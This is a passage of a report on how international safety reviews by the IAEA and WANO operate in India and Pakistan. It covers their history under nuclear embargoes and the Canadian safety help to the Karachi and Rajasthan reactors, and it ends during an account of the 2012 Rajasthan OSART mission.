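# Nuclear safety reviews in India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

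## What does a nuclear safety review examine, and how does it differ from safeguards and security inspection?

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear power stations. Neither has joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and includes almost every other state. They admit no foreign inspectors to the places where they make and keep their weapons, but both have invited foreign engineers into their power stations for weeks at a time to watch the staff at work and record shortcomings.

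Two organisations arrange most of these visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, sends a team when a government asks for one. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members are the companies and state enterprises that run reactors, has its members review each other confidentially.

India and Pakistan are secretive about their military nuclear work but open about their civilian work. The scope and rules of safety reviews explain much of this difference.

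Under the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise not to pass nuclear weapons on and to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material, and in return keeps the right to civilian nuclear technology.

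India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it let five states keep their nuclear arsenals indefinitely while all others gave up the option. One of the five was China, which had beaten India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. Pakistan would not give up the nuclear option while India kept it. India exploded a device in 1974, and both countries tested weapons in May 1998. Today neither could join as a nuclear-weapon state unless the members amended the treaty. To join as non-nuclear-weapon states, they would have to dismantle their arsenals, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991.

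The NPT has no article on reactor safety. The IAEA writes safety standards and sends safety missions under its own Statute, and a state can join the agency without joining the treaty. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, states report to one another on their civilian power plants. Pakistan joined the agency in May 1957 and ratified the convention in 1997, according to its IAEA legal record, *Pakistan, Islamic Republic of*. India has also belonged to the agency since 1957, and joined the convention in 2005.

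The state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation of India Limited (NPCIL) runs about two dozen reactors at seven stations: Tarapur, Rajasthan, Madras, Narora, Kakrapar, Kaiga and Kudankulam. Most are heavy-water reactors that Indian engineers developed from a Canadian design. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) runs six Chinese reactors, four at Chashma, in Punjab, and two larger ones at Karachi, where it shut down an old Canadian unit in 2021.

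### Safety, security and safeguards

Nuclear safety, security and safeguards are separate jobs with separate inspectors, though people outside the field use the terms loosely. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and limiting their harm. Nuclear security means preventing theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection through which the IAEA verifies that nuclear material and plants are not used for a weapons programme.

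*The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), by the International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the IAEA, distinguishes safety from security by the cause of the danger. Safety specialists deal with events nobody intended, such as an earthquake, a burst pipe or an operator following the wrong procedure. Security specialists deal with intelligent adversaries who study the defences and try to get round them. Safeguards address the possibility that the state itself might divert its own nuclear material into bombs.

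An emergency diesel generator is a safety matter because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the generator drives the pumps that carry this heat away if the electricity grid fails. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the emergency power and three reactor cores melted. The national regulator inspects the generator under national law and can order repairs or stop the reactor. In India the regulator is the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB), and in Pakistan it is the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority (PNRA). A visiting IAEA or WANO reviewer may also look at the generator, watch a test start and read its maintenance history, but can only write advice.

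The perimeter fence is a security matter. Guards and the state's security agencies look after it, and national authorities check their work. The IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) also conducts review visits, which likewise require an invitation. Its reviewers compare a country's security arrangements with the relevant conventions and IAEA guidance, according to the Stanley Center (2019), an American policy institute. They advise the national authorities but do not act as inspectors.

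Safety, security and safeguards inspections all cover the spent fuel store, usually a deep pool of water in which used fuel cools for years. A safety reviewer asks whether the water will keep covering and cooling the fuel if a pump fails. A security inspector asks whether an intruder could reach the pool and damage it. (INSAG considers sabotage a much greater danger than theft at a power station, except where the operator loads fresh fuel containing plutonium.) A safeguards inspector counts fuel assemblies, checks seals and reviews surveillance camera recordings to determine whether the pool holds exactly as much fuel as the operator declared.

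The safeguards inspector is also the only one of the three international visitors who has a right to visit. A state that has signed a safeguards agreement cannot turn inspectors away without breaking it. The inspectors report to the IAEA, whose governing board can take a breach to the United Nations Security Council.

The IAEA's conclusions depend on what a country's safeguards agreement covers. In an NPT member without nuclear weapons, the agreement covers all nuclear material in the country. Pakistan's agreements are item-specific, meaning each covers only named plants and materials. The IAEA lists one from 1993 for a nuclear power station supplied by China, and others from 2007, 2011 and 2017 for later Chinese-supplied stations. India's agreement, in force since 2009, likewise covers only the facilities India has listed. The IAEA can therefore report that the safeguarded fuel at Chashma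 is where it should be, but it cannot report on unsafeguarded material elsewhere in Pakistan.

In practice, safety and security measures can help or hinder each other, and INSAG gives examples of both. A thick containment building holds in radioactive material after an accident and also keeps attackers out. But a barrier that slows an intruder will also slow a repair crew, and a guard post may have safety equipment in its field of fire. A safety reviewer walking through a plant will therefore see locks, barriers and guards, whatever the terms of the visit.

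Safety and security specialists also handle information differently. A safety engineer wants every plant with the same valve to hear about a fault in it, whereas a security officer wants almost nobody to hear about a weak gate. *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), lists communication, transparency and confidentiality first among the areas where the two fields meet. A state with secrets to keep will find it easier to host safety engineers than security officers, provided the engineers ask only about safety.

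### How an OSART mission works

The IAEA's main review of a working power station is the OSART mission, named after the Operational Safety Review Team that carries it out. The agency set up the programme in 1982, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, and sent the first team to South Korea the following year. The IAEA brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* lists 213 missions to 119 plants in 37 countries by May 2022, including one mission to India and six to Pakistan.

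To request a review mission, a government writes to the head of the IAEA's safety and security department 18 to 24 months ahead and names the plant. The agency sends a mission only at the state's request, as it notes in its published report on a British station. About a year before the visit, two IAEA staff members spend two to four days at the plant, teach its managers the method and agree with them on the exact scope. The host normally pays, though the IAEA's technical cooperation fund can cover the cost.

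The plant then compares its own practice with the IAEA safety standards and prepares an advance information package, which reaches the team at least a month before the visit. The package describes the plant's organisation, operating practices and general design, and includes figures on its safety record. The plant's managers therefore decide what the reviewers first learn about it.

Two IAEA officials lead the team, which also includes up to 16 outside reviewers, mostly from power stations in other countries, and up to three observers from plants expecting their own mission. In a leaflet for hosts, the IAEA (2023) asks for reviewers with at least ten years in the nuclear field and five as supervisors, and bars nationals of the host country.

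According to the IAEA, the January 2004 mission to Chashma, for example, had reviewers from Canada, Slovakia, Britain, France, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Germany and South Korea, along with three agency staff and an observer from China, whose engineers had designed the plant. They travelled to Chashma on a Friday, trained over the weekend and met the management on Monday 12 January. They presented their findings at the plant on Wednesday 28 January and to the chairmen of PAEC and PNRA in Islamabad the next day.

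A full review of a plant in operation covers ten areas:

- leadership and management for safety
- training and qualification
- operations
- maintenance
- technical support
- feedback from operating experience (whether the staff learn from mishaps, their own and other people's)
- radiation protection
- chemistry
- emergency preparedness and response
- accident management

The host can add other areas to the review, such as plans to run an ageing reactor beyond its original lifetime. A pre-OSART mission reviews a new reactor and also covers commissioning. It ideally takes place three to six months before the first fuel is loaded.

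Reviewers read documents and interview staff, but the IAEA expects them to spend more than half of the review in the plant, watching people work. Each reviewer has a counterpart, often a senior manager, who checks that the reviewer has understood what he or she saw. The team meets every afternoon to compare notes. A senior employee of the plant, called the host plant peer, attends those meetings and can object on the spot. The team leader also briefs the plant manager daily, so hardly anything in the final report should come as a surprise.

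Reviewers work from small findings to a general problem. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer finds an unlabelled valve, a drawing two revisions out of date and an unsigned test form. None of these matters much alone, but the reviewer groups them and looks for a common cause, perhaps that nobody in the maintenance department checks finished work. If the team agrees and the weakness could affect safety, they call it an "issue" and classify it.

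The IAEA's *Corporate OSART Guidelines* (2022), the manual for missions to an operator's head office, defines each class of finding exactly. A recommendation means that the operator falls short of an IAEA safety standard, and the reviewers must cite the relevant passage. A suggestion is advice on improvement that is not primarily about a shortfall against the standards. A good practice is proven, markedly better than what the reviewers have seen elsewhere, and suitable for others to copy. If the host found a problem before the team arrived and has a credible plan and a budget to fix it, the team records a self-identified issue and gives credit for the work. This gives managers a sensible incentive to disclose faults they expect the team to find.

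On the last day, the reviewers present their results at an exit meeting and leave a copy of their technical notes with the plant manager. The team leader turns the notes into a report, and the plant and the national regulator may comment on it before it is final. The IAEA aims to issue the report within three months.

About 18 months after the mission, a few members of the team return for roughly a week. They grade each issue as resolved, making satisfactory progress or making insufficient progress. The IAEA reports that in 93 follow-up visits between 2001 and 2018, more than 97 per cent of findings fell into one of the two better grades. However, "satisfactory progress" includes problems that the plant has not yet fixed, and the sample contains only plants whose governments asked the team back.

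### What OSART reviewers leave out, and who reads the result

The IAEA's manual for plant missions, the *OSART Guidelines* (2022), is public, so a host knows the questions in advance. The IAEA tells hosts in its 2023 leaflet that security issues are outside the scope of an OSART mission, though reviewers bring any they notice to the plant manager's attention. Head-office missions also exclude security, except that reviewers should check that safety measures do not weaken security and vice versa. The team may therefore ask whether a locked door would delay the fire brigade, but whether the lock would stop a burglar is outside its scope.

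Individual reviewers' notes are restricted documents. Papers of general interest go to the whole team, while specialised papers go only to the expert who reviews that area. The finished report goes at first only to the IAEA, the operator and the regulator. This restriction lapses after 90 days unless the host country asks the IAEA to keep it. Many hosts publish the full report themselves, and the IAEA puts the main conclusions of unrestricted reports on its website.

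Reports are therefore published by default, but the state can veto publication. Under the rules for head-office missions, the IAEA publishes good practices immediately but publishes criticism only after the 90 days and with the state's consent. The agency also adds mission findings to a database that goes back to 1991, excluding reports that a government keeps restricted, and shares it on request within the nuclear industry.

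The host government chooses the plant and agrees on the scope with the reviewers before they travel, which protects it more than any of these rules do.

### WANO peer reviews

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test and spread radioactive material across Europe. Operators elsewhere concluded that Soviet plant staff had worked largely cut off from the experience of their colleagues abroad, and that an accident at one operator's plant damaged the prospects of all the others. Walter Marshall, who headed Britain's state electricity generator, led the effort to unite operators from East and West, and they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) at a meeting in Moscow in 1989. WANO is a company registered in England, with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo and offices in London and Shanghai.

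Membership in the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does not depend on a country's position on the NPT, because its members are operators rather than governments. India's NPCIL and Pakistan's PAEC both belong. According to *WANO Peer Review Milestone 'A Significant Accomplishment'* (Dalton, 2010), the association announced in New Delhi in February 2010 that every commercial nuclear power plant in the world had received a peer review.

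A WANO review resembles an OSART mission in its daily routine. In both, a team from outside the organisation reads an information package, interviews staff, watches work and discusses emerging problems with counterparts at the plant. An OSART mission measures the plant against IAEA safety standards, which set out what a plant should do to be safe, while a WANO review measures it against what the best plants achieve. WANO also reviews reliability, meaning whether the station keeps producing electricity.

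WANO's *Performance Objectives Factsheet* (2023) contains fifty such objectives, seven of them for head offices. They include safety culture, operator training, water chemistry, fire protection and severe accidents. None deals with guards, fences or protecting material against theft. WANO publishes the objectives without their detailed criteria, and a plant need not meet every criterion to count as excellent in an area.

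Where a plant falls short, the reviewers write an "area for improvement". WANO does not publish the resulting report. Members can consult review results on a members-only website, according to WANO's guideline for new plants, *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025). After each review, WANO also gives the plant a confidential numerical rating of its safety relative to the rest of the world's industry. The Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) describes this rating as feedback for chief executives.

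The argument for this secrecy is that people admit more when neither newspapers nor a rival will read what they say, but secrecy also means outsiders have to take the results on trust. People who live near Kaiga or Chashma can learn that a review took place, but rarely what it found. Rollenhagen (2003), a safety researcher in Sweden, thought the process was in many ways an ideal tool for improving performance, though one with many challenges. It might well be ideal for plant managers while being of little use to people who live nearby.

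Since the Fukushima accident, WANO has moved towards reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. Between reviews, it tracks each plant's performance data and uses them to decide how much attention the plant needs. OSART missions, by contrast, take place only when a government requests one.

One of WANO's two special kinds of review, the pre-startup review, takes place one or two months before a new reactor receives its first fuel. This is usually after the hot functional tests, in which staff bring the plant to operating temperature and pressure without fuel. Reviewers watch a crew handle problems on the control-room simulator. Any gap that threatens nuclear safety should be closed before the reactor first starts a chain reaction. WANO members must host the review, though WANO may narrow it if an IAEA team has recently reviewed the same areas and the operator shares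 that team's report. WANO opened an office in Hong Kong in 2012 to carry out its post-Fukushima recommendations on these reviews (WANO, 2019).

A corporate review examines an operator's head office, including whether the board hears bad news, whether stations get the money and staff they need, and whether anyone independent checks on them. This matters in countries where one state enterprise runs every reactor, as in India and Pakistan, because a weakness in head office affects all the stations. By 2018 every WANO member had been through at least one such review.

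### Reviews of the regulator

OSART and WANO teams do not set out to judge the regulator, and a plant can be well run under a weak one, at least for a while. The IAEA reviews regulators through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). The host regulator first assesses itself against the IAEA safety standards. Senior regulators from other countries then spend about two weeks with its staff. They read the laws and regulations, ask how the regulator grants licences and enforces its orders, and accompany its inspectors on inspections. They pay particular attention to independence: whether the regulator can shut a reactor down against the wishes of the ministry or company that wants it running, and whether it has the money and people to form its own opinion. The team reports recommendations, suggestions and good practices, and a follow-up mission comes a few years later. AERB and PNRA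 have both hosted IRRS missions.

### What a reviewer learns, and what stays out of view

After three weeks at a plant, a competent safety reviewer knows whether operators follow written procedures or work from memory, how long faults wait for repair, and whether managers leave their offices to see the work. The reviewer has also read the accounts of past mishaps and judged whether anyone learned from them. The plant's owners might prefer to keep these findings quiet, since much of this is embarrassing and some of it could hurt the operator commercially or politically, but almost none of it would help a foreign government count warheads.

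Safety reviewers do not need to know how many weapons the country has, where it keeps them, or how its enrichment and reprocessing plants work. They can assess an emergency plan without learning how many armed guards would respond, and judge the cooling of a spent fuel pool without asking where the fuel will go afterwards.

The distinction between safety review and safeguards is least clear in refuelling. Operators refuel India's heavy-water reactors while they are running. Fuel removed early contains plutonium better suited to bombs than fuel left in for the usual period, so the rate of refuelling is a clue to a reactor's purpose. Fuel handling is also an ordinary safety subject, and WANO has an objective for it. An experienced reviewer who spent two weeks observing refuelling would probably notice if the machine was working at several times the normal rate.

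What safety reviewers see at Chashma and Karachi is hardly sensitive, because safeguards inspectors already account for the fuel there. It is more sensitive at an Indian reactor outside safeguards. The government can keep an OSART mission away from such a reactor by naming a different plant in its request letter, two years ahead. WANO reviews every commercial plant its members run, so the host has to rely on the reviewers to keep what they see confidential.

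## How did India and Pakistan get foreign safety help while under nuclear embargoes?

Canada built the first heavy-water power reactors in India and Pakistan, but in the 1970s it stopped helping both countries run them. Engineers at Rajasthan and Karachi had to keep the reactors running without the designers' help. Canada resumed its help in 1989, but only for safety, and kept its ban on ordinary nuclear trade with both countries.

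### The Canadian cut-offs

Canada's reactor design, the CANDU, runs on natural uranium and holds its fuel in hundreds of pressure tubes rather than in one large vessel. In 1963 Canada agreed to supply one to India, for a site in Rajasthan. It was modelled on a reactor at Douglas Point in Ontario that did not enter service until 1967, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (1996), an anti-nuclear group. Pakistan ordered its reactor from Canadian General Electric in 1965. According to *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)*, by the physicist Mian (2000), Pakistani engineers had no part in designing or building it, and essentially all the equipment came from abroad. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state reactor company, promised technical support for as long as the reactor ran.

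In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had given it. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India and tried for two years to negotiate stricter safeguards. The talks failed, and Canada formally ended the cooperation in May 1976, as the anti-nuclear campaigner Martin recounts in *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan*. That December Canada announced that it would supply only countries that had joined the NPT or accepted IAEA safeguards on their entire nuclear programme, known as full-scope safeguards. Pakistan would do neither, so it lost Canadian help more than two decades before its first nuclear test.

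In *CANDU or CANDON'T*, Bratt (1998) lists the sales that Canada cancelled: a turbo-generator for India worth C$6 million, a fuel fabrication plant for Pakistan worth C$3.5 million, C$12 million of heavy water, and just over C$1 million of spare parts. Losing the spare parts probably mattered more than their price suggests, because few companies outside Canada made parts for CANDU reactors.

The embargo affected power stations that IAEA inspectors could already visit, while CIRUS, which had made the plutonium for the explosion, was not under safeguards and kept running. In Pakistan, the embargo made safeguards harder to apply. PAEC built its own fuel plant and began loading this fuel at Karachi in 1980, so inspectors could no longer rely on knowing how much fuel had been imported. In late 1981, the head of the IAEA told its governing board that the agency could no longer certify that nobody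 had diverted spent fuel from the reactor. Pakistan accepted additional surveillance equipment, and the IAEA gave its assurance again in early 1983.

Engineers at both stations also lost contact with others who ran the same kind of reactor. When a pressure tube split at the Pickering station near Toronto in 1983, the Canadian investigation was relevant to Rajasthan, whose tubes were made of the same type of zirconium alloy. India still received some news of accidents abroad. *International Co-operation*, a chapter of the Indian regulator AERB's own history, describes an international incident reporting system that began in 1980. India has contributed to it from the start, but the system covers important events at reactors of every type. An engineer who wanted to know how fast a CANDU pressure tube ages needed inspection records from other CANDUs, and most of those were in Canada.

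Mian measures the effect on Karachi by energy availability, roughly the share of its maximum output that a plant can deliver over a year. This fell from 53 per cent in 1974 to 41 per cent in 1976 and under 3 per cent in 1979. It never exceeded 48 per cent between then and 1997, and the reactor's lifetime average up to 1997 was 28.6 per cent, among the lowest in the world. Among CANDU-type reactors, only the first unit at Rajasthan had a lower average, at 23.1 per cent.

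The embargo explains only part of this. Mian also blames PAEC's management, since output stayed low long after Pakistan had learned to make its own fuel. The Indian figures give him some support, because the reactors that India built for itself at Madras, Narora and Kakrapar after the cut-off had lifetime averages between 46.5 and 70.6 per cent, though their operators were just as isolated. At Karachi, low output was probably related to low safety, although the two are not the same. Equipment failures shut the reactor for an average of 52 days a year, on top of 78 days for planned maintenance.

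### The CANDU Owners Group

The Chernobyl accident in 1986 led Canada to reconsider. Its deputy prime minister, Herb Gray, later told Parliament that the government had then decided to give countries such as India and Pakistan public information to help them maintain their reactors safely (debates on openparliament.ca). The information went through the CANDU Owners Group, which AECL and three Canadian utilities had founded in 1984 to share research and operating experience.

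Martin's extracts from the owners group's annual reports show how the contact grew. India and Pakistan joined the group's information exchange programme in mid-1989, and each paid $20,000 for the part-year. That November the group invited their station managers to a conference in Ontario with managers from Canada, Argentina and South Korea. In 1991 it sent 92 technical reports to Pakistan, 38 to South Korea and 20 to India. Pakistan had only one CANDU, and its engineers evidently had a lot to learn. In early 1993 seven Canadians spent most of a week at Rajasthan to compare notes on running a plant. NPCIL had asked for the exchange, and the owners group arranged it under WANO's auspices.

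Regulators of CANDU-type reactors formed the CANDU Senior Regulators Group, which meets once a year. AERB lists the members as India, Canada, South Korea, Romania, Argentina, Pakistan and China, and India hosted the November 2005 meeting. Indian and Pakistani regulators could therefore meet to discuss faults in the same type of reactor.

### Keeping the Karachi reactor running

By the end of the 1980s the Karachi reactor was in poor condition. In early 1989 it spilled 40 tonnes of heavy water, almost a third of its stock, and had to close for several months. A Canadian team that visited that year found leaking heat exchangers, a refuelling machine that stuck, a blockage in one fuel channel, and computer problems. The trade press reported that staff had discovered many effects of ageing only when something failed catastrophically.

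In 1990 the CANDU Owners Group began to assess the reactor, with the Canadian government's approval and under an IAEA steering committee. In May 1991 the group signed an agreement with PAEC to manage a project called Safe Operation of KANUPP, after the plant's initials. Canada had no nuclear cooperation agreement with Pakistan, so the IAEA's involvement gave it some political cover. The IAEA also requires that none of its assistance be used to further a military purpose, a condition Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs restates in *Harnessing Nuclear Technology for Peace and Prosperity*.

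The project combined inspections of the plant with a new safety analysis of the original 1960s design. A New Brunswick utility audited radiation protection and checked the main steam and feedwater pipes for erosion and corrosion. In December 1993 the station's staff removed a stuck fuel channel, supervised by an AECL team. During the same shutdown, AECL researchers inspected eight fuel channels, as an IAEA team had recommended.

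Meanwhile, Canada's nuclear regulator had concluded that the reactor should not be running. In May 1992 the IAEA sent the Canadian government a report on the improvements Karachi needed to reach an acceptable safety standard. The regulator's staff read it and questioned how anyone could justify continued operation. In November the regulator's president advised the foreign ministry that, on the limited information available, continued operation was "imprudent". Canada passed this opinion to Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, and the agency's staff met the Canadian regulators in March 1993 to discuss it.

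Pakistan kept the reactor running anyway. By 1993 its government had approved $32 million for the safety project, about half of what the plant had originally cost. Mian cites an estimate that closing and dismantling the reactor would have cost about twice as much as the project. PAEC may also have feared for its budget if it had no working power reactor before the first unit at Chashma was ready.

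The Karachi reactor's design life ended in 2002, but it did not close until 2021. According to the IAEA, it received safety upgrades, was relicensed in 2003 and 2006, and was upgraded again in 2014, 2015 and 2018. IAEA experts were still advising the plant in 2018, as part of a technical cooperation project for Pakistan's whole nuclear power programme. By then the project had absorbed four older ones, and it went on to organise more than 45 expert missions and workshops, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA helps streamline Pakistan's nuclear power programme*. Isolation still affected Pakistan's newer plants, and IAEA reviewers remarked on it at Chashma in 2004.

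### The safety exception and the fuel for Tarapur

Other suppliers gradually adopted rules like Canada's. The United States responded to India's 1974 test by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, and halted its own nuclear exports to India a few years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. In 1992 the group made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, which ruled out both India and Pakistan. It waived the condition for India in 2008. The embargo was never complete, because Russia and China kept honouring older contracts with the two countries, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

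The group's guidelines make an exception for safety. In exceptional cases, a member may supply a country that lacks full-scope safeguards if the supply is essential for the safe operation of an existing plant and that plant is under safeguards. The supplier should inform the other members and, where appropriate, consult them, but it does not need their permission.

Russia used the exception in 2001 to send fuel to Tarapur, a station near Mumbai with two small American-built reactors. The United States had supplied their fuel until 1980, and France and China did so later. The reactors were under safeguards, and Russia argued that they needed the fuel to operate safely. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*, the US State Department called the shipment a violation of Russia's commitments and said that an "overwhelming majority" of the suppliers' group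 had expressed strong concerns at a meeting the previous December.

In March 2006 Russia announced that it would supply Tarapur again and cited the same exception. The American position was more awkward this time because the United States had promised India in July 2005 to seek changes to its own laws and the group's guidelines, partly so that Tarapur could have fuel. India's Ministry of External Affairs, in *Response of Official Spokesperson of the Ministry of External Affairs to questions* (2006), pointed out that India had asked the United States for the fuel first and that American law prevented the supply. When a journalist asked whether the group had to approve the Russian sale, an Indian spokesman replied that Russia had notified the members and identified the clause, and that this answered the question. The Indian Embassy in Washington published the exchange.

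The same spokesman argued that a shortage of fuel would have affected Tarapur's operation "under reliable and safe conditions". This treats reliability and safety as one issue, although the exception distinguishes between them. A reactor without fresh fuel gradually loses power and then has to stop, and a stopped reactor is generally less dangerous than a running one. It still needs working pumps, valves and instruments, so the exception makes good sense for spare parts but much less for fuel, which is mainly needed to keep producing electricity.

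### American and Indian regulators

The United States also discussed safety directly with India. According to AERB, the contacts began in July 1994, when the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, visited India with a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The two sides agreed to discuss emergency procedures, fire safety, ageing materials and design. AERB's chairman took a team of engineers to the United States that October, and the NRC's chairman visited India in February 1995.

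In March 1998 AERB's leaders travelled to the NRC to plan three joint projects, including one on fire protection. Fire was a sensible subject, since a turbine fire at Narora in 1993 had cut off the power supply to a reactor there. In April the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, spoke at a fire safety conference at AERB.

India tested nuclear weapons the following month, and the United States broke off the contacts. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee agreed in November 2001 to resume them, and the next NRC chairman to visit, Richard Meserve, arrived with a team of 15 in February 2003 (AFP, *US, India resume nuclear cooperation*, Dawn, 2003). Fire safety and emergency procedures were on the agenda again. The break therefore held up work for almost five years on problems that both regulators already considered important. It is hard to see what the United States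 gained from it, because India kept its weapons.

The contacts then became routine. AERB counts nine further meetings over about five years, and two of its younger officers spent a year at the NRC. The two regulators later formalized their exchange of safety information in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Arrangement between the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2013). They were still holding technical meetings in August 2025, according to AERB (2025).

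### Did safety help also help the weapons programmes?

Canada reacted to the 1998 tests differently from the United States. In the House of Commons of Canada's *FAIT Committee Meeting* (1998), foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy listed the measures against India, including a ban on military exports, an end to most aid and opposition to World Bank loans. He did not mention the CANDU Owners Group. In June, according to a news article reproduced in Probe International's *No wrongdoing in sale of reactors, says minister* (1998), the opposition politician Bill Blaikie demanded that Canada recall the group's experts, saying they were "aiding and abetting the nuclear arms race". Gray replied that the experts gave safety advice for civilian reactors and that the IAEA had recommended this.

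The case for unconditional help is that radiation harms people who had no say in their government's weapons policy. Karachi had about 10 million inhabitants in 1998, and the reactor stood about 20 kilometres from the city centre. Suppliers also had a selfish reason to help. Mian suspects Canada feared that an accident at Karachi would damage the reputation of CANDU reactors everywhere and hurt its own reactor business.

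Martin makes the fullest case against this help. India and Pakistan had no clear division between civilian and military nuclear work, so in Martin's view aid to civilian work also aided military work. Indian engineers could apply whatever they learned from Canadians at Rajasthan to the reactors that India had copied from it, most of which were outside safeguards. Martin also argues that the old reactors at Rajasthan and Karachi would probably have had to shut without Canadian help, so refusing it would have been a powerful sanction.

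The history of the embargo counts against that last argument. Pakistan had run the Karachi reactor for more than a decade without Canadian help, even in years when it produced almost no power. Indian officials said in 1995 that they would replace the pressure tubes in Rajasthan's second reactor themselves if Canada refused to help, "even if it takes longer". Refusing help was therefore likely to leave both countries with the same reactors in worse condition.

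The argument that safety help frees resources for weapons is harder to assess. The money was small, and Pakistan's government approved $32 million for the Karachi project itself. Even at full power, the plant would have supplied less than 1 per cent of the country's generating capacity. Skilled people were probably scarcer than money. Pakistan was building a reactor at Khushab to make plutonium for weapons, which, like Karachi's, reportedly used natural uranium and heavy water. Every Canadian specialist at Karachi could in principle have released a Pakistani one for Khushab. Mian also raises the possibility that PAEC diverted or copied technology imported for Karachi, but offers no evidence that it did. Pakistan made its first bombs from enriched uranium, which does not require a heavy-water reactor.

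Martin also suspects that Canadians probably passed on their knowledge of handling tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that builds up in a CANDU's heavy water, as a matter of worker safety. Tritium endangers workers, but it also increases the explosive power of some nuclear weapons. Martin is guessing about the transfer, but the concern is reasonable because the same skill serves both purposes. After the 1989 spill at Karachi, the IAEA similarly feared that someone might divert heavy water, and in 1990 it extended safeguards there to cover it.

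Canada set limits on its help but applied them loosely. Gray told Parliament that Canada had made available only "publicly known non-proprietary information", and only to keep Canadian-supplied reactors safe (openparliament.ca). The owners group's annual reports describe broader help. AECL staff had supervised repairs inside the Karachi plant, and in 1995 the group arranged for Canadian experts to visit Narora and Kakrapar, two stations that Canada had not supplied and that were outside safeguards. Topics at the two stations included pressure tube maintenance and the use of training simulators. Martin's organisation asked for a list of the information Canada had provided, but the government refused.

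The limits had some effect. The owners group complained in its 1994–95 report that Canadian export restrictions were impeding the flow of information to India and Pakistan, and in 1995 it had to ask the government how far it could go in helping with the new pressure tubes at Rajasthan. Canada kept the help mostly to advice, inspection and training, and did not resume general sales of equipment and fuel, but it could not stop an engineer from using the same knowledge at another reactor. India stayed in contact with the group long after the dispute, and the Government of India's *National Report, Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2022) still listed their exchange of information.

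## What have international reviewers examined and found in India?

In the exchanges of the 1990s, Canadian and American visitors gave advice, and Indian engineers adopted what they found useful. In a peer review, the visitors also record what their hosts do badly. India accepted its first peer review in 1998, the year it tested nuclear weapons. Since then, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has reviewed every Indian nuclear power station, an IAEA team has reviewed one, and foreign regulators have twice examined India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB).

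### WANO's reviews since 1998

The Nuclear Power Corporation of India Limited (NPCIL) was a founder member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). According to the Government of India, engineers from NPCIL's Madras station made the first WANO exchange visit, to a plant near Moscow, and in 1998 NPCIL invited a WANO peer review team to one of its plants. A review at Narora followed. India's nuclear weapons tests in May 1998 stopped visits by American regulators for several years, but WANO continued its reviews and had covered every nuclear power station in the country by early 2010.

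By August 2022, WANO had reviewed most Indian plants twice, and some three or four times. It had also carried out six pre-startup reviews of new reactors. NPCIL asked for the first of these in 2006, before any other member in WANO's Tokyo region had requested one. WANO reviewed NPCIL's head office in Mumbai in 2015 and returned in 2017 to check on progress.

WANO teams reviewed Rajasthan 2 and Rajasthan 3 and 4 in 2019. The pandemic then prevented reviews in India for two years, until a team visited Kakrapar 1 and 2 in 2022. On WANO's four-year cycle, the Rajasthan reactors were due for another review in 2023 and Kakrapar 1 and 2 in 2026. Kakrapar 4 started up in December 2023, Rajasthan 7 in September 2024 and, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026), Rajasthan 8 on 30 November 2026. Each of these new reactors was due for a review before it started up.

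NPCIL does not publish WANO's findings, but the government publishes some figures on how much NPCIL tells other operators. NPCIL sent WANO 41 reports on mishaps and their lessons in 2015, 32 in 2017 and 54 in 2021. The rise seems more likely to reflect greater candour than more mishaps, since NPCIL's reactors produced a larger share of their maximum output in 2021–22 than in any year before. Indian stations also reported 105 significant events to AERB between 2019 and 2021. Four reached level 1 on the seven-level international scale for nuclear events, and the rest ranked lower.

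The findings do circulate inside India. In *Questions and Answers on National Report for 9th RM of CNS*, AERB told a foreign government that Indian assessments of safety culture draw on abstracts of WANO reviews, event reports and audits. NPCIL also sends teams from its other stations to review each station every three years. WANO has trained more than 200 NPCIL engineers in peer review, and about 65 have served as WANO reviewers. These reviewers see how other operators do the same work, which may be as useful to NPCIL as the written findings.

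### The IAEA at Rajasthan, 2012

India did not ask for an OSART mission until after Fukushima. In April 2011, about six weeks after the accident, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh's government announced that it would invite a team and promised a law to create an independent nuclear regulator. The team came a year and a half later, which is about the normal wait for an OSART mission, but the law took much longer.

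The government named Rajasthan 3 and 4, two 220-megawatt heavy-water reactors of Indian design that had entered service in 2000 and were already under IAEA safeguards. The site had three other working reactors, and NPCIL was building two larger ones there.

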